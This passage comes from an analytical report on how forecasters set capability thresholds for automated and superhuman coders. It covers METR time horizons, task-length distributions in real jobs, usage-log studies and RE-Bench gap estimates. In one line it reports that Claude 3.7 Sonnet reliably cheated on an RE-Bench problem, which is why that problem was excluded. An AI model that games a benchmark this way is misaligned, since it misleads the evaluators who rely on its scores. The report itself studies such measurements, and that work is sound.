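Kokotajlo also argues that an AC might not need to manage the longest projects when it arrives, provided that its successors improve quickly enough that their horizons always exceed the tasks they have reached. Lifland says he does not fully understand this argument. With a doubling time of four months, a one-year horizon becomes an eight-year horizon a year later (own arithmetic). A company could start a five-year project with the first system and hand it to better ones as the hard parts came up. But the threshold then depends on the speed of progress, which the forecast is supposed to predict. The argument also fits poorly with the group's definition, which is based on how productive one particular system would be in a present-day company.

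In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo was still asking whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough for an AC or whether it needed 100 years. Three months later, Kokotajlo (2026) cut his median from three work-years to one. He gave only "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6" as his reason and did not explain how he got from one number to the other.

A forecaster can reasonably revise the threshold after seeing a new model. If Claude Opus 4.6 did more in real work than its horizon would suggest, then each horizon corresponds to more ability than the forecaster had assumed, and an AC needs a shorter horizon. The April update mentions that coding agents had become far more useful, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. But Kokotajlo does not compare this with what he would have expected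 at that horizon. Without the comparison, the same model may count twice in his forecast, once because its long horizon brings the current level closer to the threshold and once because the model lowers the threshold.

The two forecasters' thresholds differ by almost seven doublings (own arithmetic), although in their model the difference delays AC by only about 14 months.

One reader of the blog offered a separate reason to lower both numbers. METR tests models in a generic scaffold, while a company would use tools suited to the job, including some the AI builds for itself. Good tools can catch errors early, save progress and split a large project into parts that a program can check. If building them requires a much shorter horizon than doing the whole project unaided, an AI could complete projects far beyond its measured horizon. The reader acknowledged, though, that dividing up an unfamiliar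 problem may itself be the long and difficult part.

The project replied that METR had since tested several scaffolds, including Claude Code, and had become somewhat more confident that its own scaffold brings out most of what a model can do. The project accepted that a slightly lower threshold would be reasonable. But better tools that helped equally at every task length would raise the current horizon without changing the threshold. The threshold should fall only if tools help more on long projects than on the tasks METR can measure. That is plausible, but METR's suite has too few long tasks to test it.

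### Tasks longer than a career

A physicist commenting on the same blog argued that thresholds as long as 125 years make no sense, because no engineer works that long. A software engineer who works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time writing software, which is a generous estimate, could complete a task of at most ten work-years. An AI with an 80% success rate at ten years would already be superhuman, and the physicist suspected that one month might be enough. Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players, so an AC could likewise arrive early on a trend that then continues. Kokotajlo accepted that a steady exponential trend with a lower threshold is a reasonable view, and noted that users of the model can select it.

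The objection is weaker than it looks, because work-years on METR's scale are not the same as years of an engineer's working life. In 2025, Lifland treated ten work-years on METR's scale as equal to six months of real work by the best engineers. If the same factor of 20 applied to his AC threshold, 125 work-years would equal about six years of such work (own arithmetic), which fits inside a career. It is unclear whether he still used that factor, and his later threshold may also be based on a different count of parallel labour. Large teams also complete projects that contain centuries of work, so a task can be longer than any one career and still be real.

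Lifland also has a definition under which a 125-year task for one person makes sense. In the AXRP interview, he says he prefers to assume that the person always finishes eventually, since someone with unlimited time could try every possible strategy. METR instead uses the times of those who succeeded. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave the example of a task that one person in 10,000 can do in an hour. This would be a one-hour task by METR's method, but Lifland's definition also counts the time the other 9,999 people would need to finish, perhaps decades of study, so the typical time would be very long. Thresholds chosen using his definition therefore do not transfer directly to horizons that METR measured with its own.

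The physicist's argument is strongest as a point about evidence. METR can pay someone to work for eight hours, and an AI company could perhaps record how long a team took over a two-year project, but nobody can time a person on a 125-year task. Lifland's number can therefore only be an input to an extrapolation. A forecaster who wants a checkable threshold has to choose a task length that people can complete, and records of how long tasks take in real occupations are one way to find such a length.

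### Working with a manager or alone

In its January note, METR says a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project while getting the same feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job with no contact at all. It says there is no right answer, because every task in its suite is self-contained, with no messages between the AI and a person during the work, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people.

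Supervision makes a large difference to the horizon an AI needs. Suppose a three-year project consists of 36 one-month pieces, an AI completes each piece 80% of the time, and one bad piece ruins the project. If the AI works alone and never notices its mistakes, it finishes about one such project in 3,000 (own arithmetic: 0.8^36). If a manager spots every failure at the end of the month and orders that piece again, the project succeeds after an average of 45 attempts instead of 36 (own arithmetic: 36 / 0.8). Real projects lie between these cases, since AI can catch some of its own errors and managers miss some. With supervision, an 80% horizon of one work-month is nearly enough. Without it, the AI needs a horizon much closer to three years, or a much better ability to find its own mistakes than METR's suite tests.

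An AC, by definition, replaces a company's coders but not its researchers, who still choose the experiments and look at the results. The AC therefore gets some feedback from people, which supports Jurkovic's lower threshold, since that allows for input from colleagues. However, senior engineers usually give the feedback that catches a flawed design early, and an AC has to replace them too. Researchers would probably notice that an experiment had failed long before they found out which piece of code was responsible. A fair threshold for AC therefore lies somewhere between the supervised and unsupervised cases, and METR cannot place it more exactly until its tasks include a manager.

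### A choice that no company will face

In the April update, Kokotajlo defines AC as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reader complained that no company will ever have to choose. Either option would badly damage a company in a race with others, so two forecasters who disagreed about whether AC had arrived could not settle this by asking what the company would do. The reader also could not tell where the milestone lay in the long stretch between the point where losing the engineers would be a catastrophe and the point where it would hardly matter. The AI Futures Project acknowledged these weaknesses and said that every alternative it had considered seemed worse.

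The part of the complaint about the long stretch can be answered, because the milestone is the point where losing AI would be as bad as losing the engineers, and neither loss has to be small. Lifland adds in the interview that the comparison ignores the disruption of taking away AI that people are used to. The milestone therefore compares output, which a trial could in principle measure. A company could give a group of engineers a set of projects to do without AI, have an AI system attempt the same projects without engineers, and see which did more.

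The half of the trial done without AI may be impossible to run. Filan, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, says METR can no longer really measure how much AI speeds up programmers, because almost nobody is willing to work without it. Lifland had hoped to set the threshold with that kind of measurement. Another reader suggested treating the milestone as reached when a company's spending on AI approaches some fraction of its payroll. Companies already know both numbers, so the test would be easy to apply. But it measures how much a company values AI, and a company may spend heavily on tools that make its engineers faster while depending on those engineers as much as before.

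## Thresholds from the lengths of tasks in real jobs

A forecaster can also derive a threshold from a record of how long the tasks in a job take and what share of working hours goes into tasks of each length. The forecaster decides how much of the work an AI has to cover and finds the time horizon that covers it. In the note on its simpler timelines model, METR lists guessing such a distribution as one way to estimate how fast the automated share of AI research rises with effective compute.

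### Most of a job and all of it

Take an invented job in which half of the hours go into tasks shorter than 10 hours. The lengths follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. One standard deviation is a factor of ten, so about two-thirds of the hours go into tasks of between one and 100 hours. Assume for now that an AI completes every task up to its horizon and fails every longer one. The horizon it needs is then

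**horizon = median length × (one standard deviation)^z**

where z is the number of standard deviations below which the chosen share of a bell curve lies. For this job (own arithmetic):

- 90% of the hours: 10 × 10^1.28 ≈ 190 hours, a little over a work-month
- 99% of the hours: 10 × 10^2.33 ≈ 2,100 hours, about a work-year
- 99.9% of the hours: 10 × 10^3.09 ≈ 12,300 hours, about six work-years

With a horizon of 190 hours, the AI does 90% of the job. A person who does only the remaining tenth could finish up to ten times as much work as before, but the company still needs that person. Going from 90% to 99.9% requires a horizon 64 times as long, which is six doublings, or 27 months at a doubling time of 4.5 months (own arithmetic). No finite horizon covers 100%, because a log-normal curve has no longest task. Forecasting when "the whole job" will be automated therefore requires another judgement,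 the choice of a share such as 99%, 99.9% or higher.

The weighting by hours matters even more than the share. Suppose the same median and spread described the number of tasks rather than the hours spent on them, so that half of all tasks took less than 10 hours. Long tasks would be rare, but they would take so much time that half of all hours would go to tasks longer than 2,000 hours. Covering 90% of the hours would then require a horizon of about 38,000 hours, or 19 work-years, instead of 190 hours (own arithmetic). A survey that lists tasks without recording how often people do them doesn't provide enough information to distinguish these two jobs.

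### A success curve in place of the cut-off

Real AI systems fail some short tasks and complete some long ones, so the forecaster can replace the cut-off with METR's fitted curve and average the curve's success rates over all the hours in the job. The table gives the results for the invented job with a slope of β = 1, calculated by numerical integration (own arithmetic).

| Share of hours completed | Horizon with a sharp cut-off | 50% horizon with a success curve |
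|---|---|---|
| 90% | 190 hours | 410 hours |
| 99% | 2,100 hours | 10,100 hours |
| 99.9% | 12,300 hours | 131,000 hours |

The curve barely changes the result for half of the job, because unexpected failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and unexpected successes on longer ones cancel out. At high shares, almost all of the work lies below the horizon, so there are few successes to offset the failures. An AI with a 12,300-hour horizon would complete about 99.2% of the hours instead of 99.9%, and reaching 99.9% would take a horizon ten times as long.

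In the invented job, an AI that met Kokotajlo's judgement-based threshold for an AC, an 80% horizon of one work-year, would complete about 98.8% of the hours. One that met Lifland's, 125 work-years, would complete about 99.99% (own arithmetic). The gap of almost seven doublings between the two thresholds could therefore come from a disagreement about the last 1% of the work.

### What workers report about their tasks

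The method's accuracy depends on data about task lengths, which were scarce until recently. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the broadest data so far. It starts from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and uses GPT-4 to select the tasks on which AI might save at least 10% of a worker's time. For 6,648 of these tasks, the researchers wrote 12,078 concrete examples and had five of 41 language models answer each one. People with experience in the occupation judged whether each example was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

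Most of the tasks take a person between one and ten hours, and 98% take between about six minutes and five days. If the lengths are log-normal, one standard deviation is a factor of about four, a much narrower spread than in the invented job. The longest 1% of tasks would contain 15 to 21% of all hours if workers do every task equally often. An AI would need a horizon of 55 to 250 hours to cover 90% of the hours, and 210 to 1,220 hours to cover 99% (own arithmetic; the lower figures count a day as eight hours, the higher ones as 24). These horizons are longer than nearly all the tasks in the survey, so they depend on the assumed log-normal shape. They also leave out all the work that GPT-4 screened out.

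The models' answers were usable without edits 60% of the time, matched an average worker 49.7% of the time, and beat one 27% of the time. Success depended only weakly on task length. The success rate was about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long, and in about half of the occupational groups the researchers could not detect any decline. The table shows a selection. Its last column is this report's own calculation from the published slopes, at a success rate of 60%.

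| Occupational group | Average task length | Answers usable without edits | Drop for a tenfold longer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 21.3 hours | 55.1% | 8 points |
| Computer and mathematical | 20.2 hours | 55.6% | 7 points |
| Management | 16.8 hours | 56.0% | 7 points |
| Construction and extraction | 12.1 hours | 68.4% | none detected |
| Legal | 10.1 hours | 49.8% | none detected |
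| Office and administrative support | 3.2 hours | 63.9% | 3 points |
| Healthcare support | 1.3 hours | 68.0% | none detected |

The shallow slope in the MIT data is a serious problem for the method. By the MIT researchers' own re-estimate, success falls about four times as steeply with task length in METR's data. On the MIT slope, an AI that completes 60% of 90-minute tasks would reach 80% only on tasks about 4,000 times shorter, or roughly one second long. On METR's curve with β = 1, the tasks would have to be only 2.7 times shorter (own arithmetic). If the MIT slope is right, length hardly limits AI on this kind of work, and no horizon marks the point at which a job is covered. How fast success rises at every length then matters more. The researchers project that by 2030 AI will complete 88 to 97% of such tasks at minimally sufficient quality. Near-perfect success at the quality of an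 average worker might come by 2035 if progress continues at its recent pace, which they doubt.

Mertens and colleagues looked for reasons why the slopes differ. Their survey has no tasks that take only a few seconds, but removing the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed its slope. Errors in the workers' time estimates flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They suspect the kind of task explains the difference, since METR's tasks have definite answers and theirs are open-ended. The format may matter as well. Every example had to fit in one prompt that supplied all the information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, so an example labelled as 20 hours long may test only the part of the job that fits this format. Raters may also accept a plausible but wrong answer to a long problem because finding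 the mistake would take hours.

### What usage logs add

Logs of AI use record tasks that people wanted done. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a million requests through its API, which lets businesses build Claude into their own software. All were from one week in November 2025, and most used Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic (2026). Claude read each transcript, judged whether the task had succeeded, and estimated how long a professional would need to do it without AI. Nobody timed people doing these tasks. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* had earlier used the same technique to estimate task times for 100,000 conversations.

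Through the API, success fell from around 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly, and extrapolating the line puts the 50% point at about 19 hours. Users there can correct Claude after every reply, which splits a long task into short ones. METR's horizon for the same model is about two hours.

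Part of the gap also arises because users bring tasks they expect the model to do well, so the logs overstate success on the job as a whole. Appel and colleagues point out that a better model might not raise the measured horizon, because users would give it harder work. Forecasters therefore cannot extend a trend in these horizons as they can with METR's fixed suite.

The report also contains a version of the length-distribution method that needs no horizon. For each occupation, the researchers multiply each task's share of the worker's time by Claude's success rate on that task, then add the results to get "effective AI coverage". Data entry workers have some of the highest coverage of any occupation, although Claude appeared in only two of their nine tasks. One of those two, reading and entering data, fills most of their day. Microbiologists have lower coverage than a count of tasks would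 suggest. Claude appeared in half of their tasks, but their most time-consuming work is hands-on research with specialised laboratory equipment. Weighting by hours changes which jobs look close to automation, but the measure cannot give a date because it has no trend to extrapolate.

### Counting a long project

Many readers of METR's trend have argued that few jobs need more than a month of planning or execution, so a one-month horizon would be enough to automate most work. In the invented job, tasks longer than a work-month take up 11% of the hours. If the forecaster assumes people can cut all of those tasks into pieces of a month or less, a horizon of 167 hours covers everything under the sharp cut-off. If the forecaster instead assumes the same tasks have to stay whole, covering 99.9% of the hours takes a horizon of 12,300 hours. That is 6.2 more doublings, or 28 more months at a doubling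 time of 4.5 months (own arithmetic).

Neither of the large datasets can settle how to count tasks. O\*NET describes a job as a list of activities, so a researcher who writes an example of one activity has already separated it from the project it belonged to. The problem is worse in Anthropic's API sample, where each record is one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. A week of work by an AI agent can therefore appear as hundreds of short tasks. Estimated human time averaged 1.7 hours per API record and 3.1 hours per Claude.ai conversation, and some of that difference probably comes from where the records begin and end.

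Someone also has to divide a two-year project into month-long tasks and revise the plan when the results do not fit together. If a person does this, an AI with a one-month horizon automates the staff but not the manager. If the AI does it, it is carrying out a two-year task. The argument for a one-month threshold is therefore much more convincing for an employee who gets regular instructions than for a whole team or company.

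AI does much worse on whole projects than on the MIT survey's examples. MIT FutureTech's announcement of the survey, *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake human workers*, mentions findings that AI still failed more than 95% of remote freelance projects. A freelance client pays for a finished product, with files, revisions and requirements that a single prompt doesn't contain.

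Using price to estimate the length of real tasks has not worked so far, though price ought to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours. OpenAI found that price did not correlate with whether models succeeded on SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of freelance software jobs with the prices attached. Writing for METR in January, a lead author of the time horizon paper said he still did not know why. Prices may partly reflect urgency or the trouble of dealing with the client, which would make them a poor measure of hours. A more worrying possibility is that hours do not predict success on this work at all. Timing engineers on a sample of the jobs would distinguish the two explanations. Kwa and colleagues ran three experiments on somewhat more realistic tasks and found little sign of slower progress on them, but did not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks an AI would need to master to replace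 software engineers.

### Checking and repairing the work

The calculation so far assumes that a task the AI completes takes no human time, but in practice someone has to check the result. Suppose a task takes a person 10 hours, the AI completes it half of the time, and checking takes one hour. The person checks every result and redoes the task when the AI fails, which takes six hours on average (own arithmetic: 1 + 0.5 × 10). If checking takes five hours, as it might for a large change to unfamiliar code, the average is 10 hours and the AI saves no time.

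The same METR author argues that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that fails half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways. If failures drop from 20% of tasks to 10% while the average repair grows from two hours to four, people still spend an average of 0.4 hours per task on repairs (own arithmetic). To estimate time saved from a horizon, he would measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and coding by hand on tasks of each length, which would require screen recordings or logs from coding tools.

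Appel and colleagues show how much reliability affects estimates of AI's productivity gains. Anthropic had estimated from the time Claude saves on each task that current AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. Multiplying each saving by Claude's success rate lowers this to 1.2 points for the Claude.ai tasks and 1.0 for the API tasks. These figures are still optimistic, because they count a failed attempt as saving nothing when it also wastes the user's time. If the tasks in an occupation also depend on one another, so that the slowest ones hold up the rest, the estimates drop to 0.8 and 0.6 points. The last few per cent of a job's hours matter so much because the tasks AI cannot do limit the gain from the rest.

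For some tasks, checking is impossible or takes as much effort as the work. If an undetected failure does 49 times as much harm as a success does good, handing over the task breaks even at a success rate of 98%. On METR's curve with β = 1, the AI's 50% horizon must then be 49 times as long as the task, so a 10-hour task requires a horizon of 490 hours. If every task in the first 90% of the invented job needed 98% reliability, the threshold would be about 9,400 hours instead of 190 (own arithmetic).

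### Why people still do ten-minute tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's announcement of its original time-horizon paper, offered horizons as a way to reconcile superhuman benchmark scores with AI's failure to automate much of people's daily work. In May 2025 the best AI systems had horizons of about an hour, yet people were still writing emails, most of which take less time than that. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, asks why so many tasks well inside the horizon remained unautomated.

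Ho puts most weight on the kind of work, since a horizon measured on software tasks may not hold for other work. He cites Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that AI would have had a horizon of hours or days in the early 1990s if researchers had measured it on chess. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple tasks on a computer screen, people succeeded about 73% of the time and needed a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI scored a little over 40%. Ho expected AI to master OSWorld by the end of 2025, so he used it to show how much horizons vary, not as a sign of a lasting limit. METR later estimated that horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on its own suite, partly because the models saw the screen poorly.

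For a forecaster, whether this gap stays constant matters more than its size. A constant factor of 40 to 100 delays a milestone by 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 24 to 30 months at a doubling time of 4.5 months (own arithmetic). In a comment on Ho's essay, Thomas Kwa of METR predicted that work closer to economic value would be harder for AI by a constant factor, and that AI would improve at it at a similar rate. Another commenter expected slower improvement, which would make the delay grow with every doubling. Kwa's early comparison of domains had found significantly different growth rates, which counts against his prediction.

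Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon further. On METR's curve with β = 1, a 50% horizon of one hour becomes about 36 seconds at 99% success, where the odds are 99 to 1 (own arithmetic, 60 minutes / 99). Ho acknowledges that people fail too, and that the right standard is unclear for most tasks. But he gives little weight to the baseliners' failures, because boredom and a pay scheme that rewarded guessing do not affect an AI.

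The remaining reason is that real tasks depend on context an AI doesn't have. Ho went through emails he had received, including one about a job, one following up on an earlier conversation, and one asking for feedback on work. An AI could have written a reasonable-sounding reply to any of them in seconds, but it would have lacked information about what Ho and the sender had said in person, how Ho wanted to spend his time, and which opportunities interested him. Giving an AI access to his calendar would be easy, but recording his conversations would take new infrastructure and raise privacy and security problems, and many people would object to it. A ten-minute task in METR's suite supplies all the context in its instructions, whereas an email that takes Ho ten minutes draws on years of knowing the people involved.

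Tests on whole jobs can complement a distribution of task lengths because they keep the context that survey examples leave out. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* tested AI agents on three tasks that people at Epoch had actually done, favouring ones that needed long planning, creativity or taste. The author spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task trying to get agents to do it without help. Three tasks are far too few to give a distribution.

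Context also limits how finely a forecaster can divide long work. Ho rejects as absurd the argument that an AI able to do every one-second task could run the whole economy because any larger task consists of seconds. He notes that each piece depends on information held in the others, and that when the whole task fails, it is hard to tell which piece caused the failure. Dividing a two-year project into months creates the same problem in a milder form, since a month is long enough to learn some of what the other pieces contain.

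## Requirements that task length does not capture

Two programming jobs that each take an engineer a month fall at the same point on a scale of task length, but they can pose very different problems for an AI. In one, the engineer writes a new program from a detailed specification, and automatic tests show immediately whether each part works. In the other, the engineer has to make a system of half a million lines "easier to use" for a manager who cannot say exactly what that means.

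Lifland and Jurkovic name five demands that task length does not capture for a coder at an AI company: large codebases, vague goals without tests, several projects that depend on one another, specialised knowledge of frontier AI development, and, for an SC, cost and speed. A forecaster can account for all of them by raising the threshold, as Lifland did when he raised it from six work-months to ten work-years. Or the forecaster can start from a test that AI will soon master and add time for each remaining demand.

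Raising the threshold makes the extra time depend on the doubling time. Lifland's factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which adds 19 months at a doubling time of 4.5 months but less than 10 months if the doubling time halves (own arithmetic). The shorter figure is right only if whatever speeds up the horizon also speeds up progress on vague goals and large codebases. With a separate number for each demand, a forecaster can update one on new evidence without changing the others.

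### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

The second method, which Lifland and Jurkovic call "benchmarks and gaps", begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning engineering problems. In one, the agent has to make a program run faster on a graphics chip, and in another, fine-tune GPT-2. Each comes with working but mediocre code, which the agent improves as far as it can. METR rescales the results so that the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight.

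Lifland and Jurkovic counted RE-Bench as saturated once an AI scored 1.5 at no more than the cost of a person. They thought the best person would average roughly that score in eight hours. They used five of the seven problems, leaving out one that a model could solve by luck and one on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. The best score in April 2025 was about 0.6, and a curve fitted to past record scores reached 1.5 sometime in 2026.

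They expected an AI at that level to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour jobs. The table lists what would still separate it from an SC, with each forecaster's median and 80% interval in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch is a forecasting company whose forecasters contributed to the same document.

| Gap | What the AI must newly be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
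|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects of up to 10,000 changed lines, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Change over 20,000 lines in files totalling up to 500,000 or more | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
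| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects of a frontier AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Everything else | Meet the full definition of an SC | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
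| Sum of medians (own arithmetic) | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland and Jurkovic calculated the horizon gap from METR's trend and used the same trend, more loosely, to estimate the gap for engineering complexity. Lifland's ranges imply an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours when RE-Bench is saturated and about 89 hours at the first milestone after that. Those five doublings would take 15 months at the three-month doubling time he expected by then (own arithmetic), compared with 18 months in his simulation.

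The gaps can be added up because each milestone includes everything in the one before it. An AI that works without tests must also handle the large codebase, so no gap can be negative, and each gap is the extra time needed once the earlier ones are closed. The simulation draws a value for every gap and adds them. The draws have a correlation of 0.7, because if one of these problems is hard for the AI field, the others probably will be too. Two gaps of 3 months, each with a 10% chance of exceeding 18 months, would both exceed 18 months 1% of the time if they were independent and 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated (own arithmetic). The correlation therefore makes very long and very short totals more likely.

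These totals are longer than the calendar time because the model assumes that AI speeds up AI research along the way. Lifland's median estimate was that an SC would speed up algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more computing power) by a factor of 8.5. Algorithmic progress is half of all progress in the original model, so overall progress would run at 4.75 times the 2024 pace. If the pace climbs steadily to that level, his 42.5 months shrink to about 21 calendar months (own arithmetic). The forecasters then subtract about a month, because companies have their models before the public does.

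Lifland's two methods roughly agree. His gaps for complexity, feedback, parallel projects, specialisation and everything else add up to 17.6 months, and raising the threshold twentyfold adds 19 months (own arithmetic). The agreement is partly coincidental, because part of the factor of 20 corrects for METR's slower contractors.

### Cost and speed

Two AIs can have the same time horizon even if one takes 160 hours and costs more than an engineer's salary to finish a one-month task, while the other takes 5.3 hours (160 / 30, own arithmetic) and costs a few dollars. An SC has to be like the second AI, because its definition requires thirtyfold speed using no more than 5% of the company's compute.

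How hard it is to meet both the cost and speed requirements depends on where the savings come from. If a model solves the same task with fewer tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes), it becomes cheaper and faster by the same factor, so one thirtyfold improvement meets both. If the tokens themselves become cheaper, speed improves much less. In the comparisons Lifland used, a 300-fold fall in cost per token came with only about a 3.5-fold gain in speed. He expected the savings to come from using fewer tokens, because the cost of a given RE-Bench result had fallen about tenfold in four months between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same price per token. But he noted that this drop was unusually large.

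The time for a thirtyfold saving depends heavily on the trend that the forecaster believes (own arithmetic):

- 1,000-fold a year: 6 months
- 50-fold a year: 10 months
- tenfold a year: 18 months

If speed needed a separate thirtyfold improvement, the total improvement would be 900-fold, which would take almost three years at tenfold a year. FutureSearch considered that too pessimistic because AI agents already worked several times faster than people. Jurkovic thought the first AI with an SC's skills might have to become 10 to 100 times cheaper to undercut an engineer's hourly pay, though he found it plausible that companies would never let costs climb that high.

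The later AC milestone drops the thirtyfold speed but keeps the 5% limit on compute, so cost still matters.

### Why FutureSearch expected longer gaps

FutureSearch's total is 1.8 times Lifland's and 2.3 times Jurkovic's (own arithmetic), even though its horizon gap is the shortest of the three. In *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*, Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch calls work without feedback the biggest point of disagreement. Companies train models on ratings from people, ratings from models that imitate people, or automatic checks such as tests. If a task takes a person six months, Schwarz argues, researchers may need about as long to produce training examples or verify an answer, so they can hardly build an AI that does the task any faster. FutureSearch also noted that agents on RE-Bench called the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts called it 3.4 times.

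Lifland and Jurkovic expected much of the skill to carry over from long projects. A month-long project already contains many sub-tasks with vague goals, so an AI that can finish one must have coped with poor feedback. Lifland built his estimate from three guesses. He first guessed that no longer being able to try many times and keep the best-scoring attempt would add 1 to 18 months. That step covers only 5 to 50% of the way to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so he multiplied by 2 to 10. Learning to do large projects would already have closed 50 to 90% of the gap, so he kept only 10 to 50% of the result. Treated as independent log-normal ranges, the guesses give a median of about 4 months and an interval from 0.7 to 27 months (own arithmetic), somewhat below the 6 months he used.

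Jurkovic's median of 3 months is harder to reconstruct. He put the whole feedback gap at 12 to 24 months and expected half of it to be closed already, which leaves 6 to 12 months. He said practice on easily checked tasks might transfer well to other tasks, but he gave this as his reason for lowering the bottom of the range. He also looked at METR's results on "messier" tasks, which lagged results on cleaner ones by 7 months for tasks of over an hour and by 15 months for shorter tasks. Those lags also suggest more than 3 months, unless the difference mostly closes on month-long projects.

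By analogy with the time horizon, Lifland treated a larger codebase as two doublings of difficulty, which take 6 months, and halved that to 3 because nothing else about the task gets harder. FutureSearch thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of half a million was a different kind of work from making small changes, and too far outside the data to extrapolate. It might require artificial training examples that nobody knows how to make. Schwarz thought unforeseen trouble was most likely to come from communication within a team of agents, which has to agree on an approach, divide the work and put the pieces back together.

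Lifland conceded that progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, but that the effect on real work was smaller than he would have expected. This concession is closer to FutureSearch's view than his own numbers are.

### What has happened since 2025

RE-Bench scores rose about as fast as forecasters expected. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The median forecast in a survey of 421 people was 1.1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) lists a lower score of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 1.27 for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026. On one problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

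Google's scores are not directly comparable with the forecasters' mark of 1.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also uses five of the seven problems, but it leaves out the two that need internet access. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two others, so the two sets share only three problems. Google also gives the agent 16 two-hour attempts and counts the best one on all but one problem.

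Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists how often each model passed on a single attempt in METR's own runs, where a pass means reaching the average score people achieved in about eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 3% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 35%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. By early 2026, one model almost always did as well as a typical professional on these problems. The pass mark is far below a score of 1.5, so this does not show that the model matched the best people.

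If Opus 4.6 was close to saturating RE-Bench, it did so with an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, compared with the 2.7 hours (162 minutes) Lifland had guessed. At his three-month doubling time, the difference would lengthen his horizon gap by about four months (own arithmetic). The interval for the 70-minute estimate, 27 to 170 minutes, just includes his guess.

Nobody can score the other gaps yet. Each is the time needed after the earlier milestones are met, and METR has not measured an 80% horizon close to a month. Harder benchmarks give only indirect evidence. SWE-Marathon asks agents to complete long tasks in realistic code repositories, and the best of nine models finished 26% at the first attempt, according to a June listing in *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026). On Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI (2026), three models tied in July for the highest share of tasks solved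 "tastefully" at the first attempt, 34.7%. These scores show that much remained undone after models passed RE-Bench, but they mix task length with complexity and quality, so they can't be used to work out how many months any one gap will take.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) criticises the habit of replacing a benchmark with a harder one once it can no longer distinguish the top models, arguing that this does not show how well an agent solves a real-world task. A list of gaps avoids part of the problem because it states in advance what the old benchmark lacked. Epoch AI makes the same point about RE-Bench, where the problems are clean, feedback is quick and little happens in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Google treats a low score on RE-Bench as evidence that a model cannot speed up AI development much, but does not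 treat a high score as proof that it can, because the benchmark covers a narrow part of what researchers do.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project checked its own forecasts and found that the 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central *AI 2027* trajectory, but uplift in AI software research lagged behind the forecast. SWE-bench Verified scores also rose more slowly than predicted, while revenue grew slightly faster. The group attributes most of the lag in uplift to having overestimated uplift in early 2025, so the lag reflects the starting point more than how quickly AI was closing the gaps.

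### Milestones that no cognitive scale can date

Some milestones depend on what people build as well as on what AI can do. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed one such milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She meant a set of AI systems, with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz for silicon wafers, run the machines that etch chips, and find new materials and energy sources when the old ones ran out.

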